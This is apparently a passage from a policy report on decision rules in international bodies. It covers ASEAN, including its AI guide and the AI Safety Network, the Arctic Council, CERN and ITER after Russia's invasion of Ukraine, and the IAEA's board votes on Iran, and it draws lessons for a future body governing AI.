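Members can also avoid the formula by acting outside ASEAN's procedures. In 2022 Laos began selling hydropower to Singapore through the Thai and Malaysian grids. The arrangement mainly required every country along the route to take part. The four countries needed contracts with each other but not the consent of the rest of ASEAN, and the arrangement still served ASEAN's plan for a regional power grid.

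### The communiqué of July 2012

In July 2012, ASEAN's foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years. The Philippines wanted the text to mention Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea where its ships had been in a standoff with China's since April. Vietnam wanted a reference to exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing and drilling, because a Chinese state company had just offered oil blocks in waters that Vietnam claims. Cambodia, which chaired the meeting, refused both. Its foreign minister argued that the disputes were bilateral and that the ministers were not a court. Other ministers offered several compromise wordings, but none satisfied everyone.

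Cambodia has no claim to the disputed reefs, but it depended heavily on Chinese loans and investment, and many diplomats concluded that it was acting for China. That September, China promised Cambodia more than $500 million in loans and grants, and a Cambodian official told reporters that China had expressed appreciation for Cambodia's work as chair. The timing does not prove a bargain between the two governments. Cambodia may have acted without instructions because it expected to gain from pleasing China.

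Consensus makes this kind of influence cheap. Suppose that an outside power can secure a member's refusal at some price, whether in aid, trade or protection, and rank ten members from the cheapest, *p*₁, to the most expensive, *p*₁₀. Under consensus, blocking a decision costs

*p*₁

Under a two-thirds rule, a decision needs seven of the ten votes, so the outside power must secure four refusals, at a cost of

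*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄

Under consensus, an outside power can block an ASEAN decision by winning over one member, probably one with little at stake, as Cambodia was in the South China Sea. To push a decision through, it has to win over all ten members under consensus but only seven under a two-thirds rule. Consensus therefore makes it hard for an outsider to use ASEAN for its own ends, but easy to keep ASEAN silent. If China or the United States disliked a proposed ASEAN position on testing AI models, one friendly member could block it.

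A voting rule might not have saved the communiqué. As chair, Cambodia ran the meeting and controlled the final text, so another member would also have needed the power to call a vote. Cambodia could also argue that the Philippines and Vietnam had blocked the communiqué by insisting on their wording. The draft covered ASEAN's whole agenda in more than a hundred paragraphs, and the ministers issued none of it because they disagreed about a few. A separate document for each subject would have limited the loss to the disputed subject without changing the decision rule.

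A week later, after Indonesia's foreign minister had toured the region's capitals, the ministers issued six general principles on the South China Sea that did not mention the shoal. Economic work hardly suffered. That November, also in Phnom Penh, ASEAN and six other countries, including China, launched negotiations on what became the world's largest trade agreement. Security talks have moved much more slowly, and ASEAN and China are still negotiating a code of conduct for the sea. VietnamPlus reports that more than 80% of the work is complete and that both sides hope to finish in 2027, although the hardest issues remain.

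### Thailand and Cambodia in 2025

Thailand and Cambodia dispute stretches of their land border, including the ground around several ancient temples. A clash in May 2025 killed a Cambodian soldier, and in July the two armies fought for five days. Dozens of people died and about 300,000 fled their homes.

ASEAN could not order either side to stop. Its charter lets the parties to a dispute ask the chair for good offices, meaning help in bringing them to talks. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, held the chair that year and hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire on July 28. American and Chinese diplomats attended, and President Trump had added pressure by telling both governments that he would not conclude trade deals with them while they were fighting. His warning was also security linkage, but in this case an outside power used trade to stop a conflict.

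The two governments then accepted observers from other ASEAN countries, who could not have deployed without their consent. When the two sides clashed in 2011, ASEAN's foreign ministers backed a plan for Indonesian observers, but the observers never deployed because the two sides, and Thailand's army in particular, would not settle the terms. In October 2025 the two prime ministers signed a fuller peace declaration at the ASEAN summit in Kuala Lumpur, with Trump and Anwar as witnesses. Thailand suspended it two weeks later, after a landmine injured Thai soldiers. Heavy fighting resumed in December and lasted until the two defence ministers signed another ceasefire on December 27. ASEAN's foreign ministers had held a special meeting a few days earlier, but the terms came from the two countries' own border committee.

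ASEAN continued its joint work throughout the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia. On October 26, the day the peace declaration was signed, the leaders also admitted Timor-Leste as the eleventh member and adopted the declaration on AI safety. Thailand or Cambodia could have blocked either decision. The digital ministers met in Hanoi on January 15 and 16, less than three weeks after the second ceasefire, and adopted a plan for the next five years. The Nation's *Middle East shock hits ASEAN* reports that the leaders agreed later in 2026 to amend the charter to reflect Timor-Leste's membership. An amendment requires consensus and then ratification by every member.

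Economic ties between the two rivals fared much worse. Thailand and Cambodia closed border crossings, and in June 2025 Cambodia stopped importing Thai fuel, fruit and vegetables and cut its internet links through Thailand. ASEAN's free trade area did not prevent any of this. The two governments kept cooperating where they were two members among many, but not where one depended directly on the other. Cambodia saw even a technical link, its reliance on Thai networks for internet capacity, as a weakness. An AI body that asked rivals to share computing power or route sensitive data through each other's territory could face the same reaction.

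ASEAN also had an advantage over SAARC because neither Thailand nor Cambodia dominates it. Indonesia, the largest member, has about two-fifths of ASEAN's population and was not a party to the dispute. If Thailand or Cambodia had boycotted the summit, the other members would probably have met anyway.

### The AI guide and the safety network

ASEAN's work on AI has so far avoided any commitment that a member might want to veto. In February 2024 its digital ministers adopted a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn called a baseline standard in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025). The guide advises organizations that develop or deploy AI on managing risks and on principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. It is voluntary and covers commercial uses but not military ones. In January 2025 the ministers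 approved an extension on generative AI and a roadmap for responsible AI. The extension covers incident reporting and model testing, which are closer to the concerns of a frontier AI body, but it is also voluntary.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI Safe, followed in October 2025. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. Its tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. The leaders left its operating framework and funding to the digital ministers and asked Malaysia, which had proposed the network, to work out the details. Malaysia's government had promoted it as one of its priority economic projects for the year, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). Presenting AI safety as economic policy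 probably made the network easier for every member to accept.

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported plans for a headquarters early in the new year. In January, Malaysia's digital minister confirmed that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). The *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* gives the lead to an existing working group of officials on AI governance and places the network below it as a "supporting" mechanism. Governments have since said more about the network's location and partners than about any models it will test.

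The network has no known voting rule. Unless the ministers gave it one, the ASEAN Charter's default of consensus applies, both to the network and to the officials above it. This probably matters little for now, because a government can ignore voluntary guidance it dislikes and so has less reason to block it. The rule would matter much more if the network began to publish test results on named models, since a member that hosts or depends on a model's developer might object.

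Funding could give outsiders influence. ASEAN's members pay equal shares of its secretariat's budget, which keeps the budget near what the poorest can afford, and foreign partners pay for many of its projects. Several of these partners are interested in AI. In January 2026, ASEAN and Japan agreed to cooperate on AI safety through the working group and the network, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In November, Malaysia asked for closer cooperation with China on rules and safeguards for AI, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). The network may be safer with help from several rival powers than with help from only one, but each donor could then look for a member willing to object to the others' proposals.

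### Keeping members in and agreeing on less

Defenders of consensus point to ASEAN's membership. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and ASEAN's members at the time spent the next decade opposing the occupation. Vietnam joined in 1995 and Cambodia in 1999. Governments with such a history could join because the others could not outvote them, and no member has ever left. Thailand and Cambodia stayed in ASEAN through two rounds of fighting, so both prime ministers were at the same summit when Malaysia needed their signatures. This record is evidence for the consensus rule, but it is not conclusive, because states rarely leave regional organizations under any rule.

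Critics reply that the members stay because ASEAN requires so little of them. *Regionalism from Above Regionalism from Below* (2024) calls this "soft regionalism", in contrast to a Western model that enforces agreements, and finds that ASEAN lacks the means to manage conflicts. The leaders still produce many documents by consensus, and adopted or noted 117 at the November 2026 summit and its related meetings, but the texts tend to include only what the most reluctant member will accept. One, on AI for small businesses, encourages members to strengthen "voluntary frameworks" under their national laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

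ASEAN's agreement on smoke from forest fires is a harder case for defenders of agreements among fewer members. It was open to all ten members in 2002 and took effect the next year, after six had ratified it. Indonesia, where many of the worst fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014. Letting a smaller group start first avoided a veto, but for eleven years the agreement did not bind the country whose participation mattered most.

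The voluntary approach to AI may owe as much to the members' preferences as to the decision rule. Singapore, which has some of the region's most developed AI policy, has also relied mainly on voluntary frameworks, so a majority vote might not have produced binding rules. Members that want binding rules can legislate alone, as Vietnam did when it passed an AI law in December 2025. A company selling the same model across the region may therefore face legal duties in Vietnam but only guidance in a neighbouring country, even though the digital ministers have called for their policies to converge.

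## The Arctic Council, CERN and ITER after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted technical cooperation more than the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia did. Most of ASEAN's members stayed out of that fighting, but most of the governments that worked with Russia responded to the invasion with sanctions, and many sent Ukraine weapons. Three bodies had to decide whether to keep working with Russia. The Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with Arctic territory, stopped meeting and then slowly restarted with Russia still a member. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, let its agreement with Russia expire but kept a limited link through a research institute outside Moscow. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, kept working with Russia and still receives Russian parts.

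### The Arctic Council's pause

The Arctic Council has eight members: Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. They set it up in 1996 by a declaration rather than a treaty, so no member has a legal duty to attend. Decisions need a consensus of all eight. Working groups of scientists and officials do most of the work, on subjects such as pollution, wildlife and oil spills. Under a footnote to the declaration, the Council "should not deal with matters related to military security", which is a narrower exclusion than SAARC's.

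Excluding military security from the Arctic Council's mandate seemed to work for 26 years. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Canada stayed away from a meeting in Moscow, but the Council otherwise carried on. Its worst failure of consensus before 2022 came in 2019, when the United States refused to accept language on climate change and the ministers ended their meeting without a joint declaration for the first time.

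Russia held the Arctic Council's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. On March 3, 2022, the other seven governments announced that they would not travel to Russia for meetings and would temporarily stop taking part in the Council and all its working groups. They could refuse to attend, much as India had refused to attend the SAARC summit in Islamabad, without the Russian consent that a Council decision would have needed. Because the seven acted outside the Council, the Indigenous organizations with permanent seats had little say, although the declaration entitles them to full consultation.

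The seven Arctic Council members other than Russia restarted some of the council's work on June 8, 2022, limited to projects without Russian participation. They needed no new decision because all eight members had approved a work plan that included these projects in May 2021, before the invasion. By common estimates, about 70 of some 130 projects resumed. The seven could not add to the plan, so this arrangement would have become less useful each year. An AI body that decides by consensus could similarly approve several years of technical work at once, so that a later dispute would not immediately leave its staff without authorized work.

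Projects that needed Russia stayed suspended. The working group on contaminants was badly affected because many of its projects aimed to clean up sites on Russian territory, such as stocks of old pesticides and sources of soot. Russia also has about half of the Arctic's coastline and much of its permafrost, the frozen ground that releases carbon as it thaws. Western scientists lost access to Russian field sites and to much of the data from them. In 2024 a Danish-led team of ecologists estimated how well the remaining research stations represented the whole Arctic. The stations had never been fully representative, and excluding the Russian ones made them less so. For some measures of the ecosystem, the resulting error was about as large as the change that climate models project by the end of the century.

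The Council's pause caused only part of this loss. Western governments and universities had cut ties with Russian institutes, and sanctions made it hard to send money or equipment, so much of the data would have stopped flowing even if the working groups had kept meeting. Russian scientists have presumably continued to take measurements at many of the sites, so some of the gap could close if exchanges resume, but the joint fieldwork missed in those years cannot be recovered.

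Norway took over the chair in May 2023 and brought Russia back in small steps. In August 2023 all eight members agreed on guidelines that let the working groups make decisions by written procedure, with members replying to documents instead of meeting. In February 2024 they agreed that the working groups could meet online. Officials from the other seven governments therefore didn't have to sit down with Russians in person, which was most of what those governments had objected to in working-level meetings. Russia, dissatisfied with the pace, suspended its annual payments that month until all members resume real work together. It had already left a smaller regional body, the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, in September 2023.

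The Kingdom of Denmark, which includes Greenland, has chaired the Arctic Council since May 2025, for a term that runs until 2027. At the handover, all eight governments endorsed a joint statement, but the meeting took place largely by video, and the working groups still met online. By then the Council had a second security dispute among its members, because President Trump wanted to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Technical work with Russia had resumed after two years, but it was much more limited than before the war.

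### CERN's two votes

Russia was an observer at CERN and never had a vote. Its scientists took part under a cooperation agreement. At the time of the invasion, the 23 states on the CERN Council were all European except Israel. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of the members represented and voting. Approving a major new programme, appointing a director-general and cooperating with other organizations are among the decisions that need two thirds of all member states. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote, and amendments to the convention need written acceptance from every member.

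When a decision requires a two-thirds majority of all the members, an abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against. With 23 members, a proposal needs 16 votes in favour, so eight governments can block it by abstaining or staying away.

The Council reached that majority quickly after the invasion. In a resolution of March 8, 2022, it condemned the war, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations (CERN, 2022). Existing work continued under a 2019 agreement, which would renew automatically for another five years unless one side gave at least six months' notice, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement when it expired in late 2024 and would monitor the war until then. The delay gave everyone a long time to prepare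 and allowed the Council to change its mind if the war ended.

The CERN Council took its final decision on December 15, 2023. Belarus's agreement was due to expire on June 27, 2024, so notice had to go out before the end of 2023. CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Russian institutions would cease on November 30, 2024, but that Russian scientists could stay if they had another affiliation. It did not publish a vote count. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which relies largely on anonymous sources, reports that 17 members voted in a secret ballot to end the cooperation. If those figures are right, that was one more than the decision needed. The article also reports that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained.

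CERN had a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental organization at Dubna, north of Moscow. It too would renew automatically unless someone gave notice. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republishes an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of the 23 members voted in June 2024 to end the agreement, three fewer than needed. An attempt in March had also failed, and Germany's abstention was decisive. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many members abstained in June and that Hungary was the only one clearly opposed.

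The two votes allow a comparison of decision rules with the same members and the same war. The table applies other rules to the reported numbers.

| Rule | Russia, December 2023 (17 for ending, 6 abstaining) | Dubna, June 2024 (13 for ending, 10 not in favour) |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all members needed to end the agreement (the actual rule) | ends | continues |
| Two thirds of the members voting needed to end it | ends | ends, unless seven or more vote against |
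| Consensus needed to end it | ends, if those who abstained stay silent | continues, because Hungary objects |
| Unanimity needed to end it | continues | continues |
| Two thirds of all members needed to renew it | ends | ends |

Governments might have voted differently under another rule, since abstaining lets them keep a link without defending it in public. Still, the last row shows that at most ten governments wanted to keep the Dubna agreement, which survived because the treaty text made renewal automatic. As with the Indus Waters Treaty, the default when members fail to decide mattered as much as the number of votes. AI institutes that agree to exchange test results would also need to choose a default. Automatic renewal would protect the exchange from a hostile minority and sometimes from a hostile majority.

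### Was CERN right to break with Russia?

Supporters of the break argued that CERN was helping institutes that had backed the war and did military research. They could point to CERN's convention, which forbids work for military requirements, a clause the Council recalled in its resolutions. The case against the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna was similar. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, told Physics Today (*With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024) that JINR collaborated with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for seeking supplies for the military. Although JINR was formally international, Russia provided nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Meduza reports that Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine at the CERN Council, called CERN's link with JINR a back door for Russian spies.

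Opponents pointed out that CERN had worked with Soviet physicists throughout the Cold War, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Science4Peace, a group of physicists formed in 2022, argued that sanctions on scientists put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt people who had risked their safety by opposing the war. It also asked whether China and other countries outside Europe would still contribute money and people to projects if a vote could exclude them. The same concern applies to any AI body in which most members are US allies.

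Mikhail Kovalchuk, who is close to President Putin and runs the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, welcomed CERN's break with Russia as a "gift" that would bring trained scientists home. According to Meduza, he also forbade his own staff to return to CERN by taking up an affiliation with Dubna. His response supports the opponents' claim that the break did little to pressure the Kremlin. But the argument that CERN should not have been training people for institutes that serve the Russian military would hold even if the sanctions changed nothing in Moscow.

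CERN's loss of Russian staff and funding was manageable. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked there before the war. According to figures obtained by The Geneva Observer, about 850 Russians and Belarusians remained by August 2023, and CERN told its Council that 55 of them were critical to running the Large Hadron Collider, its main accelerator. The laboratory had nearly three years to spread the affected scientists' knowledge and help them find other employers, and about 90 found one in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in contributions to running costs and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades, according to Physics Today. Russia's earlier contributions stayed in use, including detector parts machined from more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet navy.

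CERN's link with JINR in Dubna is now very limited. Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general at the time, said that JINR would continue to take part but that the restrictions of March 2022 would remain. There are no new joint projects, and only scientists who were already involved with CERN may participate. A CERN spokesman called the relationship symbolic. It still has some value as a channel for cooperation that could widen after the war, but young physicists cannot join, so the number of participants shrinks as people leave. The agreement should run until January 2030. CERN's *Two hundred and twenty-eighth session of the Council* (2026), the summary of the Council's June meeting, lists no item on Russia or Dubna.

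### ITER: unanimity and a magnet from St Petersburg

ITER's seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The reactor is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release more energy than it takes to heat them. Members' votes are weighted by their contributions. The EU pays 45.6% of the construction cost and Russia 9.1%, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, which relays reporting by Euronews. Each of the other five pays about the same as Russia. The EU therefore has by far the largest vote, as the United States did in the satellite organization Intelsat, but the EU needs the support of at least one other member for a majority.

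The most important decisions require unanimity, so the weighted votes matter less than they seem to. Forethought lists the adoption of the voting system itself, the rules of procedure, the election of the director-general, the budget, changes to cost sharing, new members and amendments. Russia, like every other member, can veto any of these decisions. In a weighted vote, a member with 9.1% of the votes could block a decision alone only if the threshold were above 90.9%.

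ITER's director-general died in May 2022, less than three months after the invasion. The members had to agree unanimously on a successor while most of them were imposing sanctions on Russia, which could have paralysed the project. They appointed Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian engineer, that September. The members may have found it easy to keep the choice of an engineer to run a building site separate from the war. It also helped that every member, including Russia, had already spent heavily and stood to lose from a delay.

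ITER's members contribute mainly components instead of cash. The founders divided the work so that each member's industry would learn to make advanced parts. This made the project slower and more expensive to manage, but it gave every member something the others needed. Russia's most conspicuous part is PF1, a ring-shaped magnet about nine metres across that helps to shape the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. Workers in St Petersburg built it, and it left by ship in November 2022, eight months into the war. Russia also supplies gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with powerful electromagnetic waves, as well as openings for the top of the reactor vessel and equipment that protects the power supply of the superconducting magnets.

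Russia has continued to deliver equipment to ITER. The first of four Russian test facilities arrived at the end of 2025, according to Soha's *Nga giao thiết bị mở đường*, and ITER's head of construction, Sergio Orlandi, praised it as on time and within budget. In September 2026, Russian and European engineers were still working together on the project. An ITER spokesperson told Euronews that all activities complied with applicable legal requirements.

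ITER's rules do not allow members to expel anyone, so removing Russia would be very hard in law. The ITER agreement took effect in 2007 for an initial 35 years, and any member except the EU, the host, may withdraw after the first ten. But a member that withdraws still owes its full share of the construction cost, so it saves little money and loses access to the results. This gives Russia a good reason to stay, since it pays about one eleventh of the cost and shares in the knowledge that the whole project produces.

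Critics object mainly to that bargain. Olena Lapenko, of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argued in January 2026 that ITER had become an exception to the sanctions that benefits the aggressor. Russian institutes gain access to advanced technology, some of which could have military uses, and the legal immunities of an international organization make sanctions harder to enforce. In her view, CERN's ability to act proves that a lack of political will holds other institutions back.

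CERN is a weaker precedent than Lapenko suggests, because its agreement with Russia had an expiry date and Russia had no vote on it. But she has a point about European policy. The EU writes its own sanctions and could have banned the shipments from Russia without asking ITER's Council, but it chose to leave room for them. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for Brussels, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but relies on Russian expertise and technology to pursue it.

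### Why the outcomes differed

| Cooperation | Russia's position | If the members decide nothing | What the others needed from Russia | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Council | member with a veto | no new work | access to about half of the region | pause, then a partial return |
| CERN and Russia | observer without a vote | agreement renews | scientists, money and some equipment | ended in November 2024 |
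| CERN and Dubna | indirect, as JINR's main funder | agreement renews | little | continues in a limited form |
| ITER | member with a veto on major decisions | Russia stays | large components that take years to make | continues |

The scope exclusion explains the least about why the outcomes differed. All three bodies have some rule that keeps military work out, including ITER, whose members may use its technology only for peaceful purposes. Yet the outcomes ranged from a complete break to almost normal cooperation. In the Arctic Council, as in SAARC, the exclusion could not keep governments participating. At CERN it even helped the case for ending cooperation, because the Council could find that its partners had not met a ban on military work.

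The decision rule had more influence on the Arctic Council. If the approval of two thirds of the members had been enough, the other seven could have approved new projects without Russia and might have had little reason to bring it back. Because the Council required consensus, they could get new work approved only by waiting for Russia, and they lost a lot of time as a result.

At ITER the rule mattered less than who the members were. Four of the seven (the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States) imposed sanctions on Russia, while China and India did not. Suppose that ITER's members could expel one another under CERN's rule of one vote each and two thirds of all members. They would need five votes, and the four would have fallen short. But if two thirds of the weighted votes were enough, the same four would have held

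45.6% + 3 × 9.1% = 72.9%

and could have expelled Russia. CERN's Council had no member in the position of China or India with a strong interest in keeping Russia, which probably did as much as the voting rule to make the break possible.

Treaty commitments explain ITER's continued cooperation with Russia well, because the ITER agreement binds its members for decades and has no provision for removing one. They do not explain why the Arctic Council, which has no treaty, ended up cooperating more with Russia than CERN did, or why the EU left ITER out of its sanctions.

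Dependence on Russia explains more of the pattern. CERN could replace Russian staff, largely by letting them change employers, but nobody could quickly build another PF1 magnet for ITER or measure Siberian permafrost from Norway. The Barents Sea cod fishery also fits this explanation, since Norway and Russia kept setting joint quotas and each country's catch depends on the other's restraint. The Arctic Council's work was still interrupted for two years despite its dependence on Russia, perhaps because gaps in environmental data cause harm slowly, while a missing magnet stops construction.

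Three bodies are too few to rank these causes. At ITER, Russia had a veto, expulsion was impossible, two important members opposed sanctions, and the reactor needed Russian parts. Any one of these might have been enough to keep the cooperation going. All three cases involve the same war, in which Russia's partners supported Ukraine but did not fight Russia themselves. A military clash between the United States and China would set the two most important members of an AI body directly against each other, and what happened at CERN and ITER does not show how a body would respond to that.

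ITER may yet show whether Russia has kept its place because of the treaty or because the other members need its parts. The PF1 magnet has already reached the site, and the other members will need less from Russia with each further delivery. If European governments begin to press for Russia's exclusion once the last essential part has arrived, the need for those parts probably protected its place. If they don't, the treaty and the presence of China and India become the better explanation.

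## Weapons inspectors: voting in the IAEA and the OPCW

Weapons inspectors can rarely separate their work from security disputes in the way that ITER's members could separate a Russian magnet from the war in Ukraine. A report that uranium is missing or that an air force dropped chlorine is itself a security matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that states do not make, keep or use chemical weapons. Members of both bodies vote on accusations against each other, and majorities in both have overruled Russia and China.

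### Who sits on the IAEA's board

The IAEA's members meet once a year in a General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most decisions about inspections. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board fills some of the seats each year (currently 13). It designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from each of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members to two-year terms under regional quotas, and they cannot serve consecutive terms. In practice the United States, Russia and China always have seats, but each has one vote and no veto.

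IAEA members have never agreed on how to measure which states are "most advanced". Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, recounts that a working group in 1988 compared six ways of apportioning seats, including by population, nuclear research and budget contributions, and concluded that none was sufficient on its own. In the 1990s, experts largely agreed on a list of criteria for the designated seats but not on how to weight them. If an AI body reserved seats for the most advanced states, its members could also struggle to agree on which states qualify after the first two.

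The board has also become hard to enlarge. A 1999 amendment would expand it to 43 seats, but only if two thirds of all members accept the change. Mayhew reports that only 68 had done so by 2025, and that growth in membership had raised the number required from 96 in 2007 to 120. A 90% majority of votes cast must also approve a list assigning every state to a region, and Arab governments have long objected to having Israel in theirs. Since 2015 Iran has complained that a few technologically advanced states hold "quasi-permanent" seats on a body that most members can never join. Iran had no seat when the board voted on its case in 2006 and 2025.

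### Simple majorities and the habit of consensus

Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the board needs two thirds of the votes cast to set the budget, appoint the director general, change its own rules, or reopen a proposal it settled in the previous four months. Other decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its obligations, need only a simple majority. Any IAEA member can also put an item on the provisional agenda, so no state can do what the United States did in the WTO and keep a subject from coming up.

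Abstentions do not count as votes, which makes a majority easier to reach. In June 2011 the IAEA board reported Syria to the UN Security Council over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. The draft resolution had 13 sponsors, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). It passed by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of the board's members voted for it. Russia and China voted against it, and the Security Council took no action.

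The board still prefers not to vote. From 2003 until August 2005 it adopted all its resolutions on Iran by consensus. These were harder for Iran to dismiss as a Western campaign, but they were also milder. In November 2003 the board deplored Iran's breaches without formally finding "non-compliance", a finding that leads to referral to the Security Council. It did not make that finding until September 2005, when it voted 22 to one, with 12 abstentions. *Iran: lack of consensus in IAEA governing board a rear step* reports that Iran's negotiator immediately responded that only 22 of 35 members had supported a resolution meant to show a broad consensus.

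Sponsors therefore keep looking for support after they have enough votes to win. In 2012 the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany jointly drafted a resolution on Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reports that objections from South Africa delayed the vote while delegates consulted. The resolution then passed by 31 to one.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

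Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report violations to the director general, who passes the report to the board. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports it to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the board can cut off technical assistance, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply.

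The IAEA statute says that the board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline, and majorities have used that freedom to delay. The board waited more than four months to report after its 2005 finding on Iran, and fifteen months after its second finding, in June 2025. During the second wait, in June 2026, it said it was ready to consider the "timing and content" of a report, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). Waiting gives the accused state a reason to cooperate, but it also opens to bargaining a step that looks automatic in the statute.

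No single state can block a finding in the IAEA's board, but any of the five permanent members can veto action in the Security Council, so the value of a referral depends heavily on whether they agree.

### Iran in 2006

An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations. On February 4, 2006, the IAEA board voted 27 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and five members abstained. Russia and China voted in favour, after Western governments had agreed that the Security Council would take no action before March.

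The Security Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for bombs. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions that December and added to them in later years.

The vote also reduced the inspectors' access. Iran resumed enrichment and stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places beyond a state's declared sites. Routine inspections of declared sites continued, but inspectors had lost the access they most needed to look for secret work. They regained it under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance as American sanctions intensified, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

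### Iran in 2025 and after

The board made its second finding of non-compliance on June 12, 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). It concerned traces of uranium at undeclared sites, for which Iran had given no credible explanation since 2019. Nineteen members voted in favour, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against (kumasi.city, *IAEA Board Condemns Iran For Nuclear Non-Compliance*). The other two members did not vote.

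Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency soon afterwards. It is therefore hard to tell from this vote alone how much of the agency's loss of access resulted from the resolution and how much from the bombing. Other votes help separate the two effects, because Iran usually responded to them as well.

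| Vote on Iran | For, against, abstaining | Members against | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | ended wider access and resumed enrichment |
| June 2022 | 30, 2, 3 | Russia, China | removed 27 of the agency's cameras |
| November 2022 | 26, 2, 5 | Russia, China | began enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow, a site under a mountain |
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso | announced another enrichment plant, then suspended cooperation after the attacks |
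| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Russia, China, Niger | cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections |
| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Russia, China, Niger | offered inspections only as part of a wider deal |

The counts for 2022 come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Board Passes Resolution Chiding Iran on Uranium Trace* and The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Both resolutions preceded any large attack on Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran retaliated each time. Davenport (2025) writes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the November 2025 resolution prompted Iran to cancel its agreement with the agency, although European governments had already angered Iran that September by restoring UN sanctions. Votes seem to have reduced cooperation, but none of the earlier ones led Iran to exclude inspectors from most of its nuclear sites, so the attacks are more likely to have caused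 that exclusion.

Support for the IAEA board's resolutions on Iran fell from 30 votes to 19 between 2022 and 2025. Most of the change was towards abstention, and some of it reflects the rotation of elected members. Iran had also lobbied for it. Iran International reported that Iran's foreign minister called his counterparts in six countries on the board, including Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan, before a vote in November 2024. Only one of the six, Burkina Faso, voted against the resolution, which passed by 19 to three with 12 abstentions. Even if every abstaining member had voted no, it would have passed by 19 to 15. Under a consensus rule, persuading one member to object could have been enough to block it.

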